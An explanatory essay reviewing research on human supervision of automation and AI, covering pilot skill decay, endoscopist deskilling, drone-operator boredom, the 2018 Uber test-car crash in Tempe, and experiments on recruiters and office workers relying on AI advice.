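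Handing a task back to a person gives them more to do for as long as they have it. In the 1992 experiments, Parasuraman and colleagues alternated ten minutes of manual work with ten minutes in which software did one of the three tasks. People generally kept the joystick target better centred when software took over another task, and they watched the gauges better too, so taking a task back should worsen performance on the others. The effect may be small for someone with experience, since the benefit of automation shrank with practice. The researchers found no sign that people were worse at a task after getting it back.

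These sessions were short and the task was simple. A real handover has its own risks, because the pilot who takes control may misread what the autopilot was doing, or each pilot may think the other is flying. An airline would probably schedule manual flying for quiet periods in good weather, when mistakes are easiest to correct but pilots learn least about emergencies.

Bainbridge recommended simulators for situations too rare or dangerous to practise in the plant, but pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She therefore thought training should teach general problem-solving strategies. She also thought operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they hardly ever have to intervene.

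### Which flying skills fade

Bainbridge expected both manual and thinking skills to decay, but in 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer had already found that manual skills lasted better. They taught people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without practice. The students could still handle the controls well but had forgotten much of the procedure, such as which step came next.

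The sixteen pilots who flew the simulator by hand had spent most of their careers in highly automated aircraft, and only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the steering instrument off. Their handling was still mostly sound. On the arrival, they missed one of 48 altitudes with the autopilot and five of 48 when flying by hand without guidance, a difference that was not statistically significant.

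The sixteen pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. All but one could tune the radio beacon that pilots used before such computers, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. But seven misjudged or missed the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three went below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a serious error. The mistakes mostly came from failing to check the chart, work out the aircraft's position and decide what to do next.

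The experimenters also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that would normally announce a fault. When an altimeter failed, all sixteen pilots said that something was wrong, but five didn't check it against the other altimeters, and twelve strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, fifteen followed the readings until they triggered the warning that the aircraft was close to stalling, and half of the pilots triggered it at least four times. They had noticed the problem, but many were slow to identify it.

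Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). This fits the idea that people watching an automated system lose their skills when they daydream instead of following along in their heads. But with sixteen pilots, the true value of the 0.56 correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Daydreaming also may not cause the mistakes, since weaker pilots may be more prone to both.

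Nobody tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the experiment shows what they could not do but doesn't measure how much skill they had lost. Forgetting is the most likely explanation, because all of them said they had practised the old method of navigation thoroughly in training and no longer used it. Pilots also rarely have to fly without a working flight computer, and an airline might reasonably accept some loss of that skill if the automation prevents more accidents than the loss causes.

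### Endoscopists before and after AI

A more recent study did measure people before and after automation, although they were doctors, not pilots. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed nineteen experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland, who examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the screen, and the doctors then did some examinations with it and some without.

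The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

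The study can't establish that the drop happened because doctors had come to rely on the AI and looked less carefully without it, though that is the obvious explanation. It had no comparison group of endoscopists who never received the system, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the drop. For example, the centres' workload rose from 795 examinations in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may have been hurried or tired. The researchers also didn't randomise which patients had the AI in the later period, so the patients examined without it may have been less likely to have adenomas.

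Another figure from the study makes me doubt the simple explanation. With the AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, below the 28.4 per cent they had found alone a few months earlier. Loss of skill could explain this if it outweighed the AI's help, but so could a change in the patients or the workload.

Three months is also a short time for specialists who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to forget how to recognise an adenoma. If the AI did cause the drop, they may have lost the habit of searching more than the ability to recognise what they find. A doctor who is used to seeing a box around anything suspicious might search less actively when the AI is off. To find out, researchers could randomly assign some endoscopists to use AI for several months, then test everyone without it, both on live examinations and on still images where the doctor knows there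 may be something to find. A doctor who had lost only the habit of searching should still do well on the images.

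## Drone operators and the driver of a self-driving test car

The harm from a lapse of attention depends partly on how long the machine can operate safely without human input. The pilots of Northwest Flight 188 paid no attention to their aircraft for more than an hour, and everyone landed safely because the plane could hold its course without them. A drone on a slow search can often go minutes without input from its operator. In March 2018, the woman supervising an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, had only a few seconds to intervene, and the car killed a pedestrian.

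### Four hours with very little to do

Mary Cummings ran a laboratory at MIT that studied how people work with automation. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) reported an experiment in which each person supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a master's thesis that Cummings supervised, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

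Thirty-nine people took part, but software failures left usable data from only thirty, aged 19 to 32. Each person supervised a boat, two unarmed aircraft and an armed helicopter, all unmanned. The mission was to search a map for hidden targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. The person chose places to search, and the software assigned a vehicle to each and steered it. Every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group, the software prompted the person to review a new plan and accept or change it. The software could not fire a missile without the person's approval.

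Hart made the mission very slow. A vehicle took nearly an hour to cross the map, and only four targets appeared in four hours, one at the start of each hour. Three people at a time sat in a mock control room, each with a separate mission. They had snacks, a spare screen with internet access, their own phones and books, and each other for company. Everyone received $125, and the best performer would also win a $250 gift card.

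Cameras filmed the room throughout. Hart counted people's attention as *directed* when they appeared focused on the mission screen, *divided* when they looked at it while doing something else, such as eating or chatting, and *distracted* when they weren't looking at it. On average, their attention was directed for 34 per cent of the time, divided for 22 per cent and distracted for 44 per cent. The main distractions were phones, homework, email and books. Directed attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off, a slower version of the vigilance decrement.

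People also made work for themselves. The mission required them to use the controls for about 1.9 per cent of the time, but they used them for 11.4 per cent, whether the software prompted them every 10 minutes or every 30. They ordered extra searches and asked for unnecessary new plans. Someone who only wanted to save effort wouldn't have done this. It looks more like boredom, in the sense of wanting something to do, although the gift card gave them another reason to try harder.

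People who spent more time at the controls found targets and destroyed hostile ones faster, but their vehicles tracked targets less well, which the software did best when left alone. For each additional percentage point of time at the controls, Hart's model predicts about 0.6 of a point less tracking. The busier people also answered questions about the mission less accurately.

### How the best performers behaved

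Hart singled out the eight people with the best scores for finding and destroying targets.

| Rank | Directed | Divided | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 4 | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| 5 | 56% | 9% | 35% |
| 6 | 21% | 9% | 70% |
| 7 | 17% | 15% | 69% |
| 8 | 41% | 23% | 36% |

The winner was a 19-year-old student who hardly spoke for four hours and kept her eyes on the screen. The man who came second spent about two hours of his session in a heated political debate with another participant, but he turned back to his mission about 84 times, or roughly once every 86 seconds. Whenever he did, the woman he was arguing with turned to a project on her own laptop. She was not among the top eight.

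Distraction didn't always harm performance. The top eight performers were distracted for 41 per cent of the time on average, compared with 44 per cent for all participants. Cummings and colleagues give slightly different figures, and report that the second-best performer was distracted for almost a third of the time but finished only 1 per cent behind the winner. They conclude that people can manage a boring job by switching their attention efficiently.

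But more distracted people also tended to perform worse. Hart sorted participants into three groups by how well they destroyed hostile targets, and the worst group was distracted for 56 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the best. Across all participants, directed attention correlated with better performance (0.37), but the result fell just short of statistical significance. The idea that regular switching is what matters also came from looking at the best performers afterwards, and it rests heavily on one man's behaviour during one argument.

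The scoring also penalised switching only slightly. It compared how long someone took to find a target with how long the target was available, which was at least an hour. Someone who looked up 86 seconds late would have used up less than 3 per cent of that time. The strategy would look much worse in a job where the target might vanish within a minute.

### Chimes to prompt a glance at the screen

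If switching attention regularly helps, an employer could prompt people to do it. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012) tested this in the same laboratory, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. Nine MIT students each did two four-hour missions. In one, a doorbell-like chime played through their headphones, more often in some periods than in others. About half the students had the chime in their first mission and the rest in their second, so that practice would affect both conditions about equally.

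The chime made no significant difference to their performance or attention, and their scores were slightly lower with it. Some students found it confusing because they were already looking at the screen and couldn't see why they needed a reminder. The participants were distracted for only 12 per cent of the time, so there was little distraction for a chime to reduce. With nine people, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

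For the most distracted student, attention did rise and fall with the number of chimes. He scored above the group's average in the session with chimes and below it in the session without them. Mkrtchyan and colleagues take this as a sign that chimes may help easily distracted people. However, his score was lower with chimes than without. The session with chimes was his first, so he may have improved with practice, and one person is very weak evidence.

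The difference between the two experiments is more striking than the effect of the chime. Volunteers doing nearly the same job were distracted 44 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 12 per cent in the second. The second group scored low on a questionnaire about how easily they get bored, and each earned $400 for two sessions. This fits the differences between people that Münsterberg and Wyatt found in factories. But within the second group, questionnaire scores did not predict performance, and the best and worst performers had the same score.

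### What military crews report

Drone crews complain of boredom. One pilot of a Predator, an American military drone, told an interviewer that about 90 per cent of the job was "sheer boredom", such as watching a house for twelve hours until somebody came out. Cummings and colleagues write that drone operators report significant boredom, and Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, write that military missions are often monotonous and leave crews bored, tired and easily distracted.

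Researchers disagree about how well laboratory experiments reproduce this. Hancock, cited by Wohleber et al., argued that vigilance declines in experiments because typical laboratory displays bore people and take away their sense of control, which real equipment need not do. Warm and his colleagues argued that the decline is likely on any display once automation turns the operator from a controller into a monitor. The crews' complaints suggest that boredom isn't only a product of bad laboratory displays. They don't show whether boredom makes crews miss things, since some of Hart's volunteers were miserable and still did the job well.

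Real missions may also be harder than the laboratory one, and a lapse in attention may matter more. Hart's mission lasted four hours, but she says real ones last 8 to 12, and a pilot flies them for months. If the pilot watching the house had looked away for 86 seconds, the person he was waiting for could have walked out and driven off.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system was on its second lap of a test route, with a 44-year-old employee in the driver's seat. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing.

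The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, had data from the car and video of the driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) allows a reconstruction of the last six seconds:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | Looks down |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
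| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, either still or moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane, which the car plans to steer around | Looking down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's lane, with a collision imminent | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
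| 0.2 | The same; the car sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | The same | Turns the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never recognised that she was walking across the road. It predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It could not classify her correctly because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. Uber's drivers, however, had trained with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

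Once the software recognised the emergency, it held off braking for a second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. The driver was supposed to use that second to take over, but the car gave her no signal that it had begun. If the maximum permitted braking could not prevent a crash after the delay, the software would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated twenty versions of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The simulated car missed her in seventeen and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

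The design therefore left the driver the part of the job the engineers had not managed to automate, as Bainbridge would have predicted. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

### What the driver was doing

The driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that it had been in her bag and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show that she was not using it. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash and on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times.

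By this measure she was distracted a little less than the man who came second in Hart's experiment. Only seven of her 23 glances in those last minutes lasted three seconds or more. But she had less time to recover. A car at 45 miles an hour covers about 330 feet in five seconds and more than a mile in 86 seconds.

Tiredness is an unlikely explanation. The driver had been at the wheel for about 45 minutes and had had the chance to sleep for seven hours the night before, and investigators ruled out fatigue as a factor. Boredom is harder to judge. The show began streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that drive can't have been the reason, but she may have expected to be bored. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself.

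The NTSB called the driver's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is consistent with the 73 trips. Looking away was still not a sensible way to save effort, because watching the road was nearly her whole job and missing a single hazard could kill someone. But no glance away had yet harmed her or got her into trouble. Like the clerk checking invoices, she had a tedious job in which most of the risk fell on somebody else.

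The driver could still respond when the car alerted her. About nineteen minutes before the crash, it warned her that the self-driving system was about to disengage, and she took the wheel three seconds later. In the crash itself, the alert came a fifth of a second before impact.

### From two people to one

When the driver began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, noting anything unusual. That autumn Uber gave both jobs to the driver, after installing a tablet that made the note-taking simpler. This let the company run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that the change came less than five months before the crash and that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people per car.

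The NTSB says that a second person in the car might have seen Herzberg, or made it awkward for the driver to watch television. But having company does not guarantee that people pay attention. The two pilots of Flight 188 distracted each other, as did people in Hart's control room. Uber's two-person arrangement was better than either of these in one respect, because the second person's job was to pay attention to what the car did.

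Uber also had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. From the recordings they did review, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anybody had watched this driver's recordings before the crash. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on her professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

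### Who was responsible

The NTSB named as the probable cause the driver's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

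This ranking is debatable. The driver's distraction came last in the chain of events and is the easiest part to see on video, but Uber had hired her as its main protection against failures it expected. Its records showed that drivers used their phones, so it could have foreseen that this protection would sometimes fail. The NTSB investigates causes and does not assign legal blame.

Only the driver faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, and a grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

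### Watching the driver's eyes

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and limited each driver to four hours at the wheel per shift, with a break after two. It tested at no more than 25 miles an hour and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also installed a camera that tracked whether the driver was looking at the road. If the driver looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video.

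The NTSB had already asked for something similar for ordinary cars that steer and brake themselves but need constant supervision. After a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, it recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged and to alert them when they aren't.

The chime alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. The driver looked down about six seconds before impact, so a chime that sounded three seconds later would have left her about three seconds. The investigators calculated that she would have had to brake fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time. She would therefore have had about one second to look up, understand what she saw and hit the brake, and she had taken three seconds to respond to the earlier, less urgent alert. She might still have slowed the car before it hit Herzberg.

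The same chime would not have sounded for 16 of her last 23 glances. A driver who wants to watch a show could learn to avoid it by looking up every two seconds. The report to a supervisor probably matters more, because a driver who expects her employer to see every long glance has more to lose by taking out her phone.

A more basic limit of a gaze camera is that it measures where someone is looking, not what she is thinking. Hart's measure of directed attention has the same weakness, since people counted as attentive if they appeared focused on the screen. Three of her eight best performers were counted as attentive less than a third of the time, so looking at the screen was only a rough guide to how well people did the job. Casner and Schooler's pilots may also have looked attentive while their minds wandered.

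A driver has to look at the road to see a pedestrian, though she can look and still miss one, so a driver who faces forward because of a chime is safer than one watching television. To find out whether the chime also keeps drivers engaged, researchers would have to stage hazards that the car doesn't report and compare how quickly drivers respond with the alerts on and off. Counting how often drivers look at the road would not answer the question, because the chime can get them to look without keeping them engaged.

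### Letting the car ask for help

Some companies now run taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, so they no longer depend on a driver's attention. Remote staff help when a car's software cannot determine what to do. For example, a car stuck behind a parked lorry can stop and send pictures with a request to go around it. A staff member answers, and the car continues to drive itself.

This suits people much better than continuous watching. The remote assistant doesn't have to detect a rare event, because the car's question alerts her. She can read a book between questions without endangering anyone, as long as the car can wait safely for an answer. If it can't proceed without one, she is in the loop for that decision but out of it for the rest of the journey. She still has to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly, which is a mild form of the out-of-the-loop problem.

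Remote help works only if the car detects that it needs help. In Tempe, the software was wrong about Herzberg for more than four seconds without recognising an emergency, so it would not have sent a request for help. For most of that time, it predicted that she would stay out of the car's way. When it recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds were left, too little time for anyone to read a message and reply. A company that removes the driver therefore needs software that can handle such emergencies itself. Uber's revised software did so in a simulation of the crash, where it recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

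## Recruiters advised by better and worse AI

A recruiter reading job applications considers a new person every minute, so she is less likely to be bored than a driver who has done the same test route 73 times. But she may still stop reading carefully if an AI gives her advice that is usually right, because reading takes effort. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to test whether better advice makes them less careful. He reports that recruiters with a less accurate AI made better decisions than those with a more accurate one. His data support this well-known finding only weakly.

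### Why better advice might lead to worse decisions

The idea comes from economic theory. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, imagine an employer who has both an AI and a worker looking for the best of several options. The AI finds it in a share *E* of cases, at no cost. The worker finds it more often the harder she tries, but if the AI has the final say, her effort is wasted whenever the AI has already found the answer. In a simple version of the model, she finds the answer in a share 1 − *E* of the cases that the AI leaves open. If she and the employer want the same thing, the employer gets the best option with probability

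*E + (1 − E)²*

Without an AI, this is 1. With an AI that succeeds half the time it is 0.75, and with one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time it is 0.91. This version exaggerates the effect, because in it a worker with no AI never fails. But it shows why an employer who needs the worker's effort might limit the AI's reliability, or give her the final say, since she tries harder when the decision is hers. If the AI is nearly perfect, the employer should let it decide.

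The same thing can happen to a worker who checks an AI's decisions. In an invented example, she loses 10 for each check she makes and 100 for each error that gets through, and a check catches 80 per cent of errors. By the rule used for the clerk checking invoices, checking is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than 10 / (0.8 × 100) = 12.5 per cent of the time, or right less than 87.5 per cent of the time.

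| AI is right | A check saves her | Does she check? | Final decisions right | Errors plus checking, per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 12 | Yes | 97% | 300 + 1,000 = 1,300 |
| 90% | 8 | No | 90% | 1,000 + 0 = 1,000 |
| 98% | 1.6 | No | 98% | 200 + 0 = 200 |

Replacing the 85 per cent AI with the 90 per cent one makes the final decisions less accurate, although the worker is no more bored or tired than before. She suddenly puts less effort into checking because she has correctly worked out that it is no longer worth the effort. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) describes a similar sudden drop in a more general model. In a real department the drop would probably be gradual, because some people find checking more of a burden than others.

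The last column shows that the better AI still leaves her better off when her effort is counted. The lower accuracy matters only to someone who minds errors more than she does or who doesn't count her effort.

### What the recruiters did

Dell'Acqua hired freelance recruiters at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' math skills, so he knew the right answer for each one. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

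Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, one that was right about 85 per cent of the time, one that was almost always right, or no AI. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They assessed four applications alone and eight with the AI, learning after each whether they had decided correctly. The main analysis covers the next 32 applications, which came without feedback. Recruiters had to click buttons to see an applicant's details, so he could count their clicks as well as measure how long they took.

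He excluded 19 people who failed an attention check. The figures below are the averages for recruiters without an AI plus his estimated effect of each AI.

| AI | Followed its advice | Right decisions | Confidence-weighted score (1 to 10) | Seconds per application | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
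| Almost perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

The recruiters with the almost perfect AI did best, even though they overruled it 15 per cent of the time. Those with the 75 per cent AI were right 1 percentage point more often than those with the 85 per cent AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The evidence of a difference between these two groups is stronger for the confidence-weighted score, which gives more credit for right decisions the recruiter was sure of. The p-value for that score was 0.05 or 0.06, depending on what Dell'Acqua adjusted for.

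The results on effort are clearer. Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 per cent AI. But recruiters with no AI took only 20 seconds per application, and the number of clicks hardly differed between groups. The 85 per cent AI therefore barely changed how people worked, while the 75 per cent AI slowed them down, so the results don't quite show that better AI made recruiters less attentive. Those with the 75 per cent AI may have been thinking harder, or puzzling over advice that contradicted their own view.

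Boredom is an unlikely reason for the difference, because everyone did the same short task and accuracy was no worse in the second half of the 32 applications than in the first. Dell'Acqua asked recruiters afterwards whether they had enjoyed the work but doesn't report their answers, so he can't rule boredom out.

On the whole, the recruiters also didn't follow the 85 per cent AI too readily. They overruled it on about 26 of every 100 applications, although it was wrong on only 15. Their accuracy implies that they rejected about 18 right recommendations and corrected about 8 wrong ones. These estimates are rough, because the same calculation for the 75 per cent AI implies that recruiters caught 24 of its 25 errors, which seems too good for people who were right 72 per cent of the time when working alone. Jason Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters who had accepted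 everything the 85 per cent AI recommended would have been right 85 per cent of the time. Recruiters who used the almost perfect AI did about as well as that.

### How far to trust the result

Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, says that recruiters with the high-quality AI did worse than those with no AI. In the data they did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

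*Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, still cites the experiment as a 2022 working paper. Nobody seems to have published a replication. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

He also objects that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI read that it had been performing "very well" and had made "a few mistakes", while the others read that theirs had been performing "well" and had made "some mistakes". Any of these words might have changed how people behaved. The practice round can't have taught recruiters much about the difference, since over eight applications the better AI would make 1.2 errors on average and the worse one 2. A replication could change only the number and keep the rest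 of the wording the same for both groups.

The advantage of the 75 per cent AI came mainly from recruiters who described themselves as experienced. They also gained less than others from the almost perfect AI, perhaps because they were too willing to trust their own judgement over it.

### When the argument fails

The theory assumes that effort improves decisions. In Dell'Acqua's model, a person who makes the effort is always right. His recruiters were less accurate alone than either AI, so they had little to gain by trying harder. The worker in the invented example also never changes a right answer to a wrong one. If she overturned about a fifth of the right answers, as the recruiters with the 85 per cent AI did, her checks would do more harm than good, and the employer should stop them.

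Even if the recruiter never makes the AI's answers worse, she and the 85 per cent AI are right 97 per cent of the time together, so any AI that is right more often than that does better unchecked than they do. The argument for a worse AI applies only if the better one is right between 87.5 and 97 per cent of the time.

It also depends on who bears the loss, because holding back reliability can motivate only people who stand to lose something from a mistake. If the employer bears half the loss, an error costs the worker only 50. She will then check only an AI that is right less than 75 per cent of the time, so she would leave even the 85 per cent AI unchecked. If the employer bears all of it, she never checks, and a less reliable AI adds errors without adding effort.

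Errors also differ in severity. Suppose that an error costs 550 in one decision out of ten and 50 in the rest, so that the average is still 100, and that the worker can tell which decisions are which. With the 90 per cent AI, a check saves 44 on an important decision and 4 on an ordinary one, so she will check only the important ones. She will do the same with the 85 per cent AI, where the savings are 66 and 6. The better AI now gives better results: about 91 per cent of decisions are right, compared with 86 per cent with the worse one.

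Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, advises organisations to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors.

### Paying people to check

With the 90 per cent AI, a check costs the worker 10 and saves her 8, so an employer could persuade her to check by paying her a little over 2 each time. She and the AI would together be right 98 per cent of the time, more often than she is with the worse AI. But the employer can't tell whether she has really checked the AI's advice or just clicked through.

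Paying her for right decisions avoids that difficulty but becomes very expensive as the AI improves. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus for each right decision would have to exceed 25 if the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and 1,150 if it is right 99 per cent of the time. Nearly all of that money would reward her for decisions the AI had got right without her. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any scheme that pays only for accuracy, the payment needed to keep people trying grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer.

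Their solution is for the employer to make the AI give a wrong answer in a known share of cases, tell workers what that share is, and pay a bonus for each planted error they correct. In the example, planting errors in 5 per cent of decisions and paying 250 for each one caught would make the expected reward for a check 0.05 × 0.8 × 250 = 10, enough to cover the cost of checking however reliable the AI is. Airports do much the same when they add fake weapons to X-ray images, and both methods work only if people can't tell the planted items from real ones. Yin and colleagues also assume that workers know the AI's error rate and calculate rationally, which the recruiters evidently didn't do when they overruled an AI that was almost never wrong.

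Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tried a simpler bonus. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to thirty distorted pictures, with an AI's suggestion beside each one. Participants could accept the suggestion or solve the picture themselves. One group earned 6p for every right answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen to solve the picture themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p for solving it themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

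The first group accepted half of the suggestions. The second group accepted only 13 per cent, but many people gamed the scheme by choosing to solve the picture and then giving the AI's answer, which happened in 45 per cent of cases. The second group's accuracy was 63.2 per cent, compared with 64.3 per cent in the first. The targeted bonus raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent, although people found the task more demanding and finished fewer pictures. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as highly significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is normally too small to distinguish from chance with sixty people per group. The targeted bonus had a more convincing effect on pictures that people tend to identify better than the AI, where accuracy rose from about 50 to 57 per cent.

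### Giving people worse advice on purpose

An employer who deliberately chooses a worse AI gets people to check its advice without paying them to do so. In the example, the worker's expected cost rises from 10 to 13 per decision. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which favours options the worker dislikes so that she tries harder to find an alternative. They suggest this could benefit the employer but don't discuss whether it would be right.

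The best defence of using the worse AI is that job applicants might benefit. If recruiters check as well as the theory predicts, 3 in 100 applicants would suffer an error with the worse AI and 10 in 100 with the better one. But in Dell'Acqua's experiment, the worse AI didn't measurably increase the share of right decisions. The employer would be accepting an AI that is sure to make more errors without being sure that recruiters would work harder to catch them, and would have trouble explaining to a rejected applicant why it hadn't used the better system. Planted errors are easier to defend, because the employer knows the right answer and can correct any that the worker misses.

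In Dell'Acqua's model, people also decide better if they believe the AI is worse than it is. An employer could therefore keep the good AI and understate its accuracy. This adds no errors, but it is a lie, and workers who learn how their decisions turned out would eventually notice.

The HBS AI Institute suggests showing people when the AI is unsure, or having them engage with a case before they see its recommendation. It stresses that Dell'Acqua doesn't recommend simply using worse models.

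### Asking for a judgement first

Under the second suggestion, a recruiter must record her own decision before seeing the AI's, so she has already done most of the work of checking. Comparing the two answers then takes almost no effort, and she has little reason to skip it, however reliable the AI is. Disagreements also show her which applications deserve a second look. However, she could record a guess to see the AI's answer sooner, and if she does the work properly, she has to do it for every application, including the many that the AI would have got right.

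A recruiter may also become attached to her own answer. In an experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers answered first and then saw recommendations from an AI that was 85 per cent accurate. Every worker improved, but only 24.7 per cent did as well as the AI would have alone. That share fell to 18.5 per cent when an HR specialist could see how much workers had relied on the AI. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) concludes from another experiment that some people rejected advice they knew was 85 per cent accurate and kept their own answers, which were right only about a quarter of the time.

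Everyone in these two experiments answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the experiments can't show whether that order helped or hurt. Holstein and colleagues mention promising results from "forcing functions", designs that make people think before they can accept advice, but say people still rely on AI too much. A fair test for recruiters would use the same AI throughout and randomly vary whether recruiters saw its advice before or after deciding. It would need to count the right recommendations they rejected as well as the wrong ones they caught, because Dell'Acqua's recruiters lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

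## Office workers using generative AI

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study got a recommendation from their AI, but an office worker who asks ChatGPT for an email gets a whole draft. As Brookings points out, she still has to guide the process, check the result, fix mistakes and take responsibility for it, so within a few minutes she both supervises the AI and does some of the writing herself.

In experiments, people became more bored when they stopped using AI and did the next task alone. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025), a Fortune article about these experiments, made the broader claim in its headline that AI "makes employees bored with their jobs".

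### Two tasks in a row

*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people. Each person did two office tasks in a row, such as writing a Facebook post, brainstorming ideas, drafting an email or writing a performance review of a subordinate. Some people used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone. The last experiment added people who used AI only for the second task and people who used it for both, according to *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring?* (Gülen, 2025).

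After each task, participants rated their sense of control, their boredom, and their intrinsic motivation, meaning their willingness to do the task because it was interesting or enjoyable. Independent judges scored the quality of the work.

People did better work with ChatGPT. Their performance reviews were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone, and their emails were warmer. But the improvement didn't carry over to the next task, which they did alone. Gülen reports that their work on that task was sometimes slightly worse than that of people who had never used the AI.

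When people went from working with AI to working alone, they felt more in control, but their intrinsic motivation fell and their boredom rose. People who did both tasks alone stayed fairly steady on all three measures.

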